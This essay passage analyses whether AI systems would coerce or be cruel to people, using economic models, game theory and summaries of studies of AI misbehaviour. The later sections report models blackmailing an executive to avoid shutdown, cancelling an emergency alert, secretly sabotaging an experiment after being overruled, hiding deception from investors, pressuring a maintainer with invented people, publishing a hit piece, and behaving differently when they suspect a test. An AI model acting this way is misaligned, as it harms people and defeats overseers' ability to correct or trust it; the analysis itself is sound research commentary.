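The compounds fit the rest of the theory fairly well. The gangs hold people in places where the local authorities may not help, and they take their captives' passports, so *ū* − *g* is very low. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also predict that trading captives makes them worse off, because they end up with whoever can get the most out of them and therefore has the strongest reason to coerce them.

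### What an AI could see

An AI could watch every worker all the time for very little money. In the worked example, the employer saw only whether the job had succeeded. If he could see the effort itself, he would pay the worker for trying and never punish her for bad luck. His expected wage bill would change like this:

| | Sees only the result | Sees the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 2.67 | 2.00 |
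| Punishment, *g* = 0 | 2.13 | 2.00 |
| Punishment, *g* = 2 | 0.53 | 0 |

If workers are free to leave, perfect monitoring makes threats useless, because an employer who pays for effort spends 2 whether or not he threatens them. If they can't leave, perfect monitoring lets him pay them nothing, and his gain from making refusal worse for them rises from 1.6 to 2, before subtracting the cost of the guns. Surveillance could therefore reduce cruelty toward people who have alternatives but increase domination of people who don't.

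Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that in standard models nobody carries out punishments when monitoring is perfect, because the threat alone makes everyone do what the employer wants. Workers would still live in fear, and real ones would sometimes fail to comply because they fell ill, misunderstood an order or refused on principle. But an AI that could tell exhaustion from idleness would have no reason to inflict much of the violence that overseers inflicted by mistake.

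Monitoring also makes it harder to run away. Suppose a worker who escapes faces a harm of 3 if her employer catches her. With a one-in-five chance of capture, her expected harm is only 0.6, and in the version where the employer sees only results, he still has to pay her an average of 1.65 in wages. If cameras and phone records raise the chance of capture to nine in ten, her expected harm rises to 2.7, which is just enough for him to pay her nothing.

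Cheap monitoring would probably extend forced labour to some jobs that used to need trust. An AI could check every weld in a factory, or notice that a worker who had pruned vines well for years was suddenly damaging them. It would have more trouble with work that depends on people reporting what they notice, because a camera can't show that an engineer noticed a strange vibration and kept quiet.

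However, work that is easy to monitor is often easy to automate. To punish bad work reliably, an AI needs a way to score it, and developers can use the same score to train a machine to do the job. The recordings would also supply training data on physical tasks, which is otherwise expensive to collect. The scam compounds may be an early example. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime has reported that the gangs running them are starting to use generative AI, and gangs don't have to confine or guard a system that can persuade strangers better than trained canvassers.

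Until there were enough robots, some work would remain easy to check but hard to automate, such as cleaning drains or picking strawberries. Coercion would be most tempting for these jobs, which are mostly the kind of low-skilled, effort-intensive work where slavery has been most common.

### The price of a captive

The last section's comparison between a captive and a machine can now take account of poor work. Let *F* be the daily cost of food and shelter, *G* the cost of guards and surveillance, and *D* the damage from resistance, including sabotage and accidents caused by fear. Let *q* be her useful output as a share of what a willing worker would produce, which covers lost skill as well as slow work. If a machine could do a willing worker's day for *M*, forced labour is cheaper than the machine only when

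$$\frac{F+G+D}{q}<M.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forced welder costs $60 a day ($15 for food and shelter, $25 for guards and $20 for damage) and does 70% as much good work as a willing one. Getting a willing welder's daily output from forced labor then costs about $86, compared with $150 in wages or $200 for a machine. If AI surveillance cut guarding to $5 and damage to $10, and raised output to 80%, the cost would fall to $37.50. Coercion would then have a larger cost advantage, unless the surveillance recordings had also helped cut the machine's cost to $30 a day, which would make the machine cheaper.

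The result can be very different for careful work. Suppose a forced technician in a chip factory has one chance in 1,000 each day of ruining a machine worth $100 million. That risk alone adds an average of $100,000 a day to *D*, far more than forcing her would save on her salary. Surveillance would have to prevent nearly all of this damage before forcing her became cheaper than paying her well. To watch her that closely, an AI would need to understand her job about as well as she did.

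## Whether competition rewards or penalises cruelty

An AI that paid its welders $150 a day would struggle to compete with a rival that got the same work out of captives for $37.50. It would have to copy the rival, find another cheap way to weld, or shrink. This could happen even if neither AI wanted to hurt people, and one with mild scruples might coerce its workers because it couldn't afford not to. But competition penalises unprofitable cruelty just as much. If frightened technicians keep ruining machines worth $100 million, the AI that frightens them will fall behind one that treats them well.

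### Selection among AIs

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition would favour ruthless AIs. Natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AIs to meet all three conditions, because companies and armies will use many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. He compares an AI that must never break the law with one that only has to avoid getting caught. The less constrained AI can do everything the other can, and it does better whenever breaking the law would give it an advantage.

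Even a small advantage would matter eventually. Suppose 1% of AIs are willing to coerce people, and this makes them spread 5% faster than the rest in each generation. After *n* generations, the ratio of ruthless AIs to scrupulous ones is

$$\frac{1}{99}\times 1.05^n,$$

so the ruthless ones are in the majority after 95 generations. That would take almost half a century at two generations a year, but only four days at one an hour. Hendrycks thinks AIs could eventually go through several generations in minutes. If coercion made them spread 5% more slowly instead, fewer than one AI in 10,000 would be ruthless after the same 95 generations. Selection can turn a small difference into a large one, but we still have to work out whether cruelty is an advantage in the first place.

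Hendrycks's examples from nature show that selection can favour violence without malice. Male lions kill cubs fathered by other males because the mothers then mate again sooner. The strategy is ruthless but not cruel, since the lion gains nothing from the cub's pain.

Weak constraints can also put an AI at a disadvantage once other people know about them. A bank that could inspect the AIs might hire one that obeys the law over one that only avoids getting caught, because the latter might steal from the bank. Selection also requires competitors, and an AI that took control of everything would have none, though Hendrycks thinks it more likely that many AIs will improve side by side.

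### Competing for customers and votes

Some experimental evidence suggests that competition makes AI systems behave worse. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of a message, and 20 people simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini each chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the more popular version. In the variant shown below, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of both versions.

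Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, checked messages from before and after the training for false or misleading claims.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained version | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
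| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou told the models to stay truthful, but one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description never mentioned silicone. The training also made Llama better at selling to both simulated customers and real people, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

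The effect was uneven, and misleading messages stayed fairly rare. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen's social media posts, while Llama's posts became more accurate. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by facts such as age and income instead of by biographies. Misleading sales pitches still became more common, but false claims in campaign statements did not, on average.

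The study measured deception, populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour, but not cruelty, which competition could affect quite differently. A seller can mislead a customer and still make the sale, but few customers would choose a seller who hurt them. They might well buy from one who hurt somebody else, since people choosing between two cheap shirts seldom know how the factories treated the workers. Competition gives an AI a reason to please its customers, but it protects other people only if customers find out how those people are treated and care about it.

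### Extortion in a repeated game

Researchers have also studied whether a player can profit from bullying the same partner again and again. They use the prisoner's dilemma, the game that Salib and Goldstein applied to humans and AIs. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that even a player who remembers only the previous round can force an unfair division on the other. One such strategy guarantees that the extorter's average gain above 1 point is three times the partner's.

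| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13, or 85% |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2, or 50% |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26, or 27% |
| Neither cooperated | 0 |

To see why it works, let *x* and *y* be the extorter's and the partner's points in a round. Count the extorter's last move as 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it didn't. The difference between its chance of cooperating next and its last move is always

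$$\frac{(x-1)-3(y-1)}{26}.$$

For example, if both cooperated, *x* and *y* are both 3, the formula gives −4/26, and the extorter's chance of cooperating falls from 1 to 11/13. Over a long game these changes must average out to zero, because the extorter can't keep becoming more or less cooperative forever. The average of *x* − 1 must therefore be three times the average of *y* − 1, whatever the partner does.

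The partner can only affect how many points there are to divide. If he never cooperates, both players average 1 point per round. If he always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 out of every 11 rounds and averages 3.73 points, while the partner averages 1.91. Always cooperating is his best response to an extorter that won't change its strategy, though he would average 3 if both players always cooperated.

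This extortion is mild because the extorter can do nothing worse than stop cooperating. An AI that could also hurt its partner would have more leverage, since refusing might leave the partner with a payoff much lower than 1.

### When extorters meet

Two of these extorters can't exploit each other. Each plays to make its gain above 1 point three times as large as the other's. Both can succeed only if both gains are zero, so they end up with 1 point each.

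Extorters do badly against one another, which limits how far extortion can spread. In a population of extorters and players who always cooperate, extorters do better than cooperators as long as they are rare. Once they make up four-ninths of the population, they meet one another so often that the advantage disappears. Extorters do worse still among players who copy their partner's last move, because those players earn 3 points a round with one another, while an extorter earns only about 1 from them.

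Stewart and Plotkin (2013) found in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that generous strategies, which forgive some cheating, come to dominate evolving populations. A generous player never does better than its partner over a long game, but two generous players do very well together. This is encouraging for relations among AIs, because a population of AIs that extorted one another would do badly and be easy for more cooperative AIs to displace.

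*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) concludes that extortion can't be the end point of evolution within one population, but finds that its prospects improve significantly when the two players come from separate populations, as when a host species enslaves the smaller organisms living inside it. The second finding is less encouraging for humans, because AIs could easily tell humans from other AIs. They could therefore extort humans while cooperating with one another, which would avoid the losses that extorters inflict on each other.

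### People who fight back

People don't always give in to extortion, even when they would earn more by doing so. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had 60 German students play 60 rounds for money against computer programs. Half the students faced extortionate programs and half faced generous ones, and nobody told them they were playing against a computer.

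The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played against, but less than the generous programs, which earned about 24 cents a round to the extorters' 20. Students cooperated in 68% of rounds with a generous program and 34% with an extorter. By the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extorter had stopped cooperating altogether. Against the harsher of the two extorters, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often earned about 1.1 cents less a round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents.

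These students could punish an extorter because it needed their cooperation, and doing so cost them only pennies. A captive who refused to work might suffer severe pain. People may also put up with more from a machine. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing against a computer. More than half of the extorters eventually earned more on average than they would have from mutual cooperation. Perhaps people feel less need to punish a machine, or they had time to learn that resisting didn't earn them more.

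Hilbe and colleagues note that extorters tend to succeed if they stick to their strategy, or change it more slowly than their partners do. AIs could probably adapt much faster than people, which would be a disadvantage because a partner who expects an extorter to give up has a reason to hold out. An AI might therefore be unable to extort people well unless it stopped itself from adapting.

### Who can replace whom

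Extortion becomes easier when only the stronger side can change partners. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) tested this in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*. One student played separate games with two others, and in some groups could replace one of them every ten rounds with a fourth student, who earned nothing while waiting. The weaker players could not change partners.

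Only 1 of 17 students in the stronger position became an extorter without replacement, compared with 13 of 29 with replacement. Those 13 earned 27.1 cents per game, and their partners' earnings fell from 22.1 to 16.1. The others in the stronger position earned 22.1. The few weaker players who tried to resist soon lost their places. Sixteen of the 29 students chose not to exploit their position, but an AI that gave no weight to fairness would have no such reason to hold back.

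The experiment gave each group only one powerful player. If a second had been looking for partners, the weaker players could have left the extorter, much as people in Thompson's model leave a greedy AI for a less greedy one. The effect of competition therefore depends on what the powerful compete for, not just how many of them there are. If AIs compete for the same workers and the workers can move, competition raises pay, and a cruel AI could lose its workers. But an AI that holds its workers captive and competes with other AIs for customers or territory gains by getting as much work out of the captives as it can.

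Competition over rank is more likely to reward cruelty than competition for profit. In the 2014 experiment, the extorters beat their partners but earned less than the generous programs. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extortion became profitable when beating the partner carried a €10 bonus. In a race where second place is worthless, an AI might accept losses that a business would avoid. If two AIs each produced 100 units, one might be able to cut its rival's output by 15 by terrorising the people the rival depends on, while losing 10 units of its own. It would do so if finishing ahead gave it control of everything, because it would lead by 90 to 85, but not if it wanted only to produce as much as possible.

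Extortion can also fail. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) reports that people tried to take more than their share in several versions of a repeated game. They succeeded only where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by switching strategies alone. In the other versions, their attempts caused cooperation to break down. A rival that dealt fairly would do better there.

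### Racing to commit

If a player profits by refusing to adapt, the partner can try the same. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that such unbending strategies can foster fairness. But if both players refuse to adapt, they can end up like the two AIs that each locked in a demand for 60% of the same resource. In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo used the term "commitment race" for the rush to commit before the other side does.

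Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units, and each holds people whom the other wants to protect. Each can commit to hurting its hostages unless it gets 75, without knowing what the other has done. If neither commits, they get 50 each. If only one does, it gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both do, both carry out their threats, and each ends up with −50.

Let *p* be the chance that the other AI binds itself. Binding is better than waiting when

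$$75(1-p)-50p>50(1-p)+25p,$$

which is true if *p* is below 25%. Neither AI can count on the other to wait, because an AI that expects its rival to wait does better by binding itself. If both choose at random, the stable result is for each to bind itself a quarter of the time. They then collide in one case out of 16, and each averages 43.75, less than it would get if neither could make threats. With ten separate disputes of this kind, the chance of at least one collision would be about 48%.

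The pressure to commit quickly makes this worse. An AI that spends another second studying its rival may discover that the rival has already committed itself, and will then have to settle for 25. It may do better not to look, since a threat can't influence an AI that doesn't know about it. AIs therefore have a reason to choose their threats before they know much about what the other side wants or how far it will go, and the hostages would suffer if the AIs misjudged either.

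An AI that could inspect its rival's code might avoid conflicting commitments by binding itself only if the rival had not. This would work poorly if both bound themselves at the same moment and neither could tell who had been first. It would help if the AIs could agree on a fair division before they gained the power to make binding threats.

Competition might select against reckless AIs. If two of four AIs carry out terrible threats against each other, the two that stayed out of the conflict will be relatively stronger afterwards. But selection needs repeated rounds, and a conflict between the first two very powerful AIs could be so destructive that no further rounds would follow.

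Competition could also favour an AI that enjoys revenge. Such an AI doesn't need to commit itself to a threat in advance, because it will want to carry the threat out, and rivals who know this may leave it alone. DiGiovanni mentions that selection pressures like those that made humans vengeful could do the same to AIs. An AI that made threats for strategic reasons could then have successors that wanted suffering for its own sake.

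### Who is watching

Other powerful agents might restrain a cruel AI even if its victims can neither resist nor leave. Hendrycks thinks AIs could cooperate with one another to gain favours in return or a good reputation. But he expects AIs to exclude humans from this cooperation once humans have little to offer, just as people cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens.

Concern for reputation could still protect humans if AIs treated cruelty to humans as evidence of how an AI would treat other AIs. Today's second-strongest AI might be helpless in a few years, so it would want to know how its trading partners treat the helpless. Suppose half of all AIs are opportunists that would cheat any weaker partner, and the rest are trustworthy. If 90% of opportunists and 30% of trustworthy AIs mistreat the people they control, an AI that sees another mistreating people should raise its estimate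 of the chance that the other is an opportunist from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. The cruel AI could then lose a lot of trade. But if 80% of trustworthy AIs mistreat people, the estimate rises only to about 53%.

Reputation protects people best where mistreating them is rare, because common mistreatment reveals almost nothing about the particular AI that does it. Humans already mistreat some animals so commonly that it barely affects their reputations. Few companies would refuse to deal with a supplier because its owner runs a chicken farm, since they don't expect him to treat them as he treats his chickens.

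An AI that cares about humans would have a more direct reason to punish a cruel AI or refuse to trade with it. This would deter cruelty only if the cruel AI valued the trade or feared the punishment more than it wanted what it could gain by being cruel. The cruel AI might also try to exploit the other AI's concern by taking humans hostage.

Some observers might even reward ruthlessness. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, small groups had to share the cost of avoiding a loss for everyone. Group members voted for representatives who pushed that cost onto the other groups and disregarded the risk to everyone. Operators might also want a ruthless AI to bargain for them, especially if the people it hurt were on the other side.

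A cruel AI that feared for its reputation could hide its cruelty, for example by keeping its captives somewhere remote and letting visitors see only the workers it paid well. But powerful AIs would have other reasons to inspect one another, such as looking for hidden weapons, and those inspections could also uncover the captives.

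## What today's AI systems do when coercion would serve their goals

Today's AI systems can put pressure on people by writing emails, publishing web pages and running programs, although they can't hold anyone captive. Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether models will apply such pressure when it helps them.

In an early test, described in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?*, Pan, Chan and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called MACHIAVELLI from 134 text-based choose-your-own-adventure games. They labelled more than half a million scenes for behaviour such as deception, physical harm and the pursuit of power. Agents trained to score points tended to lie and cause harm. Telling a language model to behave morally made it less harmful but usually lowered its score.

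We can't learn from these games whether cruelty works, because the writer of each story decided whether it would. If betraying the duke wins the throne, that may be because the writer thought it would make a better plot. The agents also had to choose from the options they were given. In later tests, models write their own messages, so they have to come up with any threat themselves.

### Blackmail in a fictional office

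In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. Palat's *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* describes the study's best-known scenario. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 learned from a fictional company's emails that the company was going to shut it down. The emails also suggested that Kyle Johnson, the executive responsible, was having an affair, and the model often threatened to reveal it.

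Other companies' models did the same. iAfrica gives these rates:

| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79% |

VentureBeat reports that leading models threatened to reveal an executive's affair at rates of 65% to 96% when they faced both replacement and a conflict between their goal and the company's. The threat is mildly cruel because it relies on the executive's fear of exposure. It is also extortion, since the model had no other reason to reveal the affair.

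The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down. Fortune (2025) quotes them as saying that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that a real workplace would usually offer better alternatives. A model about to be shut down also has little to lose by making a threat, so even a 1% chance of success may seem worth trying for. An AI that expected to keep working with people would have to consider how they would react. The high rates are therefore good evidence that these models lacked strong scruples about blackmail in the simulation, but poor evidence that blackmail would be their best option elsewhere.

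In a more extreme scenario from the same study, the executive was trapped in a server room and would die without help. The model could cancel the emergency alert, and most models were willing to do so. This is worse than blackmail, but it isn't a cruel strategy, because his death would have saved the model whether or not he suffered.

Torture is very different from either scenario. Blackmailing someone can take one email about a secret already discovered, but torturing someone means continuing to hurt them while they beg for it to stop. Many people who would threaten to expose an affair would never hit anyone, and the same might be true of a model.

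### Training models not to blackmail

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Anthropic now thinks the blackmail came mostly from the text models learn from before safety training. Palat quotes the company as blaming stories about evil AIs that want to preserve themselves. The safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, which did little to prepare a model for acting on its own.

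Anthropic tried to reduce this behaviour with different kinds of training data. Training a model on examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations only reduced its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, including the blackmail test, from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%. They got the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much text by training the model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although these texts were unrelated to the blackmail scenario.

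The scenario was the same after training, so blackmail would have been just as useful. This supports Thorstad's point that an AI might have something to gain from harming people and still not do it. It is also better evidence than a chatbot's promise to behave, because the models had the chance to act. But a good score can partly reflect practice on similar tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial temptations, yet in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

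Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic withheld the full results from the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the safety report that came with the model, because Haiku 4.5 often said that it was in a test and the company didn't trust its behaviour to be representative, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The later post nevertheless lists Haiku 4.5 as the first model with a perfect score.

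Whether a model thinks it is being tested seems to affect its behaviour a lot. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. Some newer models may therefore behave worse in real use than in tests. Tests could also make models look worse than they are, since a model that treats the emails as fiction may resort to blackmail because the story seems to call for a villain.

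### Deception without threats

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports on a search for failures in newer models from six developers. It describes four, none of them blackmail. In one scenario, a model working for an AI company had objected to an experiment that it thought would stop another model from withdrawing consent, and the project leader had overruled it.

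Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 was the only other model to hide its interference, which it did in one run. Nearly all the others sometimes interfered without permission but told the team. A model in this position can often achieve its goals through deception, without giving anyone a reason to fight back.

Lynch and colleagues adjusted the scenario until it produced interesting failures, especially in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the results don't rank the models fairly. The samples are also small. By the statistical method they use, a model that never misbehaved in 20 runs could still have a true misbehavior rate of up to about 16%. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini's output mentioned that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in 7 of those runs and in 4 of the other 8, so there was little visible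 difference between the two groups.

Another scenario bears more directly on the fear that AIs will help cruel operators. A company founder asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to help him close his start-up. In one run, it helped him hide a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors, and refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In another, it warned the investors against his wishes. A ruler with a model like this would often get his way, but couldn't always count on it to obey.

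### Real people as targets

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that some of the models it was testing had been acting against real people. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had run hacking challenges 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

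In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused to approve the code. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

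AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though some of the agents' actions had limited effects. The worst attempts failed, in several cases only because people were alert. AISI describes no threats against the maintainer. Fake supporters can make it awkward for a maintainer to say no, but using them is closer to fraud than to cruelty.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive people or specifically told it not to. In several runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports that AISI said the behaviour was more severe than it had expected.

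AISI isn't sure whether the agent knew its targets were real. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes three earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems because of a badly configured test. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the systems were real and kept going. Mythos 5 worked out that it was on the live internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A newer, unreleased model realised the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Role-play is therefore only a partial excuse, because a model can hurt real people while believing they are fictional.

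In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes what a different agent, MJ Rathbun, did in February 2026 after he rejected its code. He helps maintain matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing graphs, which requires a human to take part in any new contribution. The agent researched him online and published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity, partly on the basis of invented details. It later apologised. Shambaugh still didn't accept the code, but the agent had carried out a public attack on his reputation.

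The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's follow-up post about the agent's anonymous operator. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the hit piece before it was published, and said they usually told the agent something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file described it as a programming god and contained instructions not to back down, but also not to be an asshole. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote the hit piece while pretending to be an AI.

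Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. A competent blackmailer would have held back the damaging material so that he had a reason to give in, but the agent published it straight away. That looks more like retaliation, which a personality file with instructions to stand its ground could easily produce.

### Strategy or character

An AI that has learned to behave like a blackmailer or a bully may keep coercing people even when it has nothing to gain. In that case, restraining it would require changing its training rather than its incentives.

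The blackmail results don't fit a purely strategic explanation very well. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) points out that models in the 2025 study blackmailed people even when their replacement would have had the same goals. Bostrom's reason for an AI to stay in existence is much weaker if its successor would pursue its goals equally well. The 2026 paper explains the blackmail as a response to threats against the model itself. On this view, a model is normally obliging because that keeps it safe, and it tries to take control when being obliging no longer works. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment by Gomez in which two models produced coercive responses without a conflict over goals or an immediate threat to their autonomy.

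*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested the blackmail scenario on Qwen models that its researchers had trained themselves. With no stated goal, the model blackmailed the executive in 11 of 60 runs (18%). With three of the four goals tested, the rate was lower, at 19 of 180 runs (11%), even though having a goal should have given the model more reason to avoid being replaced. The fourth goal, which put results above ethics, raised the count to 23 of 60 (38%). Telling the model to care less about ethics seems to have mattered more than giving it something to achieve.

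The models may still have been acting strategically, since a model might value its own survival or misjudge what would help it. But if they were imitating blackmailers from fiction, the tests are weak evidence of how a calculating AI would behave, and a model could also act out a crueller story even when cruelty would gain it nothing.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that a model expressed hostility to humans for no apparent benefit. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code without telling the user. When they then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

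This effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so bad code alone didn't cause it. Apparently, the effect depended on the assistant betraying somebody. One plausible explanation is that training a model to act like someone who would secretly sabotage a customer's program also makes it more like that person in other ways.

Later work supports this explanation. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about sports, getting misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponded to a "toxic persona" and helped control the behaviour. Training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the change.

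A chatbot that praises slavery isn't enslaving anyone and may only be imitating a villain. In a more worrying follow-up, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained models on programming tasks the models could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also became more willing to help malicious people and sabotage safety research. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, up to 70% of the misalignment in reward-hacking models persisted after standard safety training. Training that rewards winning can teach more than the developers intended, which also fits the earlier finding that competition for customers and votes can make models more misleading.

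A company might therefore end up with a hostile model without wanting one or gaining anything from its hostility. The arguments about wages, guards and sabotage would not fully apply to such a model, because it might hurt people even when it had a better way to achieve its goals.

### How training could produce spite

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé and colleagues (2023) consider how an AI might come to want others to do badly, which would mean a negative *w* in the formula *U* = *G* + *wH*. An AI could pick up spite from human writing, or acquire it because spite helped it perform well in training. DiGiovanni suggests that it might then want to hurt others in general or only those who had wronged it.

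A simple market, which is not an example from Macé and colleagues, shows how spite could be useful. Two AIs sell the same product. Each chooses how many units to make, at no cost, and the price in dollars is 12 minus the total number of units. If they make *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub> units, the first AI's profit is

$$q_1(12-q_1-q_2).$$

An AI that wants only profit makes (12 − *q*<sub>2</sub>)/2 units. Two such AIs therefore make 4 each, sell them at $4 and earn $16. A spiteful AI that dislikes a dollar of its rival's profit as much as it likes a dollar of its own instead maximises

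$$(q_1-q_2)(12-q_1-q_2),$$

which is largest at 6 units whatever the rival does. An ordinary rival then does best by cutting its production to 3, and the price falls to $3.

| | First AI's profit | Second AI's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is spiteful | $16 | $16 |
| Only the first is spiteful | $18 | $9 |
| Both are spiteful | $0 | $0 |

Developers who kept whichever AI made the most money could select the spiteful one without knowing why it did better. A spiteful AI has this advantage only when its rivals back down. If developers often tested spiteful AIs against each other, both AIs would earn nothing, and developers would start to select against spite.

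Even if training did favour spite in a market like this, the AI might only have learned to dislike a competitor's profits, which is far from wanting people to suffer. Emergent misalignment gives some reason to worry that a narrow lesson could generalise that far, but it doesn't show that this one would.

### Near misses

A near miss in alignment could also give an AI a negative *w*. An error that reversed the sign of *w* would not affect an AI with a *w* of zero, but the more an AI cared about people, the more harm the error could do. DiGiovanni therefore warns that slightly better alignment could increase this particular risk.

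A bug at OpenAI shows how such an error can go unnoticed. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) reports that a code change flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally have made the model produce gibberish, but the same mistake also flipped the sign of a penalty meant to keep its writing natural, so the text stayed fluent. Because the human raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, the model soon produced only sexually explicit text.

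A near miss can also come from an AI that cares about conscious beings but misunderstands happiness, a possibility DiGiovanni takes from Bostrom. Such an AI might fill the world with suffering minds while believing they were flourishing. Unlike an AI with a reversed sign, it would not want to hurt anyone, but it would deliberately create as many of these minds as it could.

Testers should easily notice that a model has started doing the opposite of what they wanted, as long as it doesn't hide this and they check before it can do any damage. In one case at OpenAI, the researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only when training had finished.
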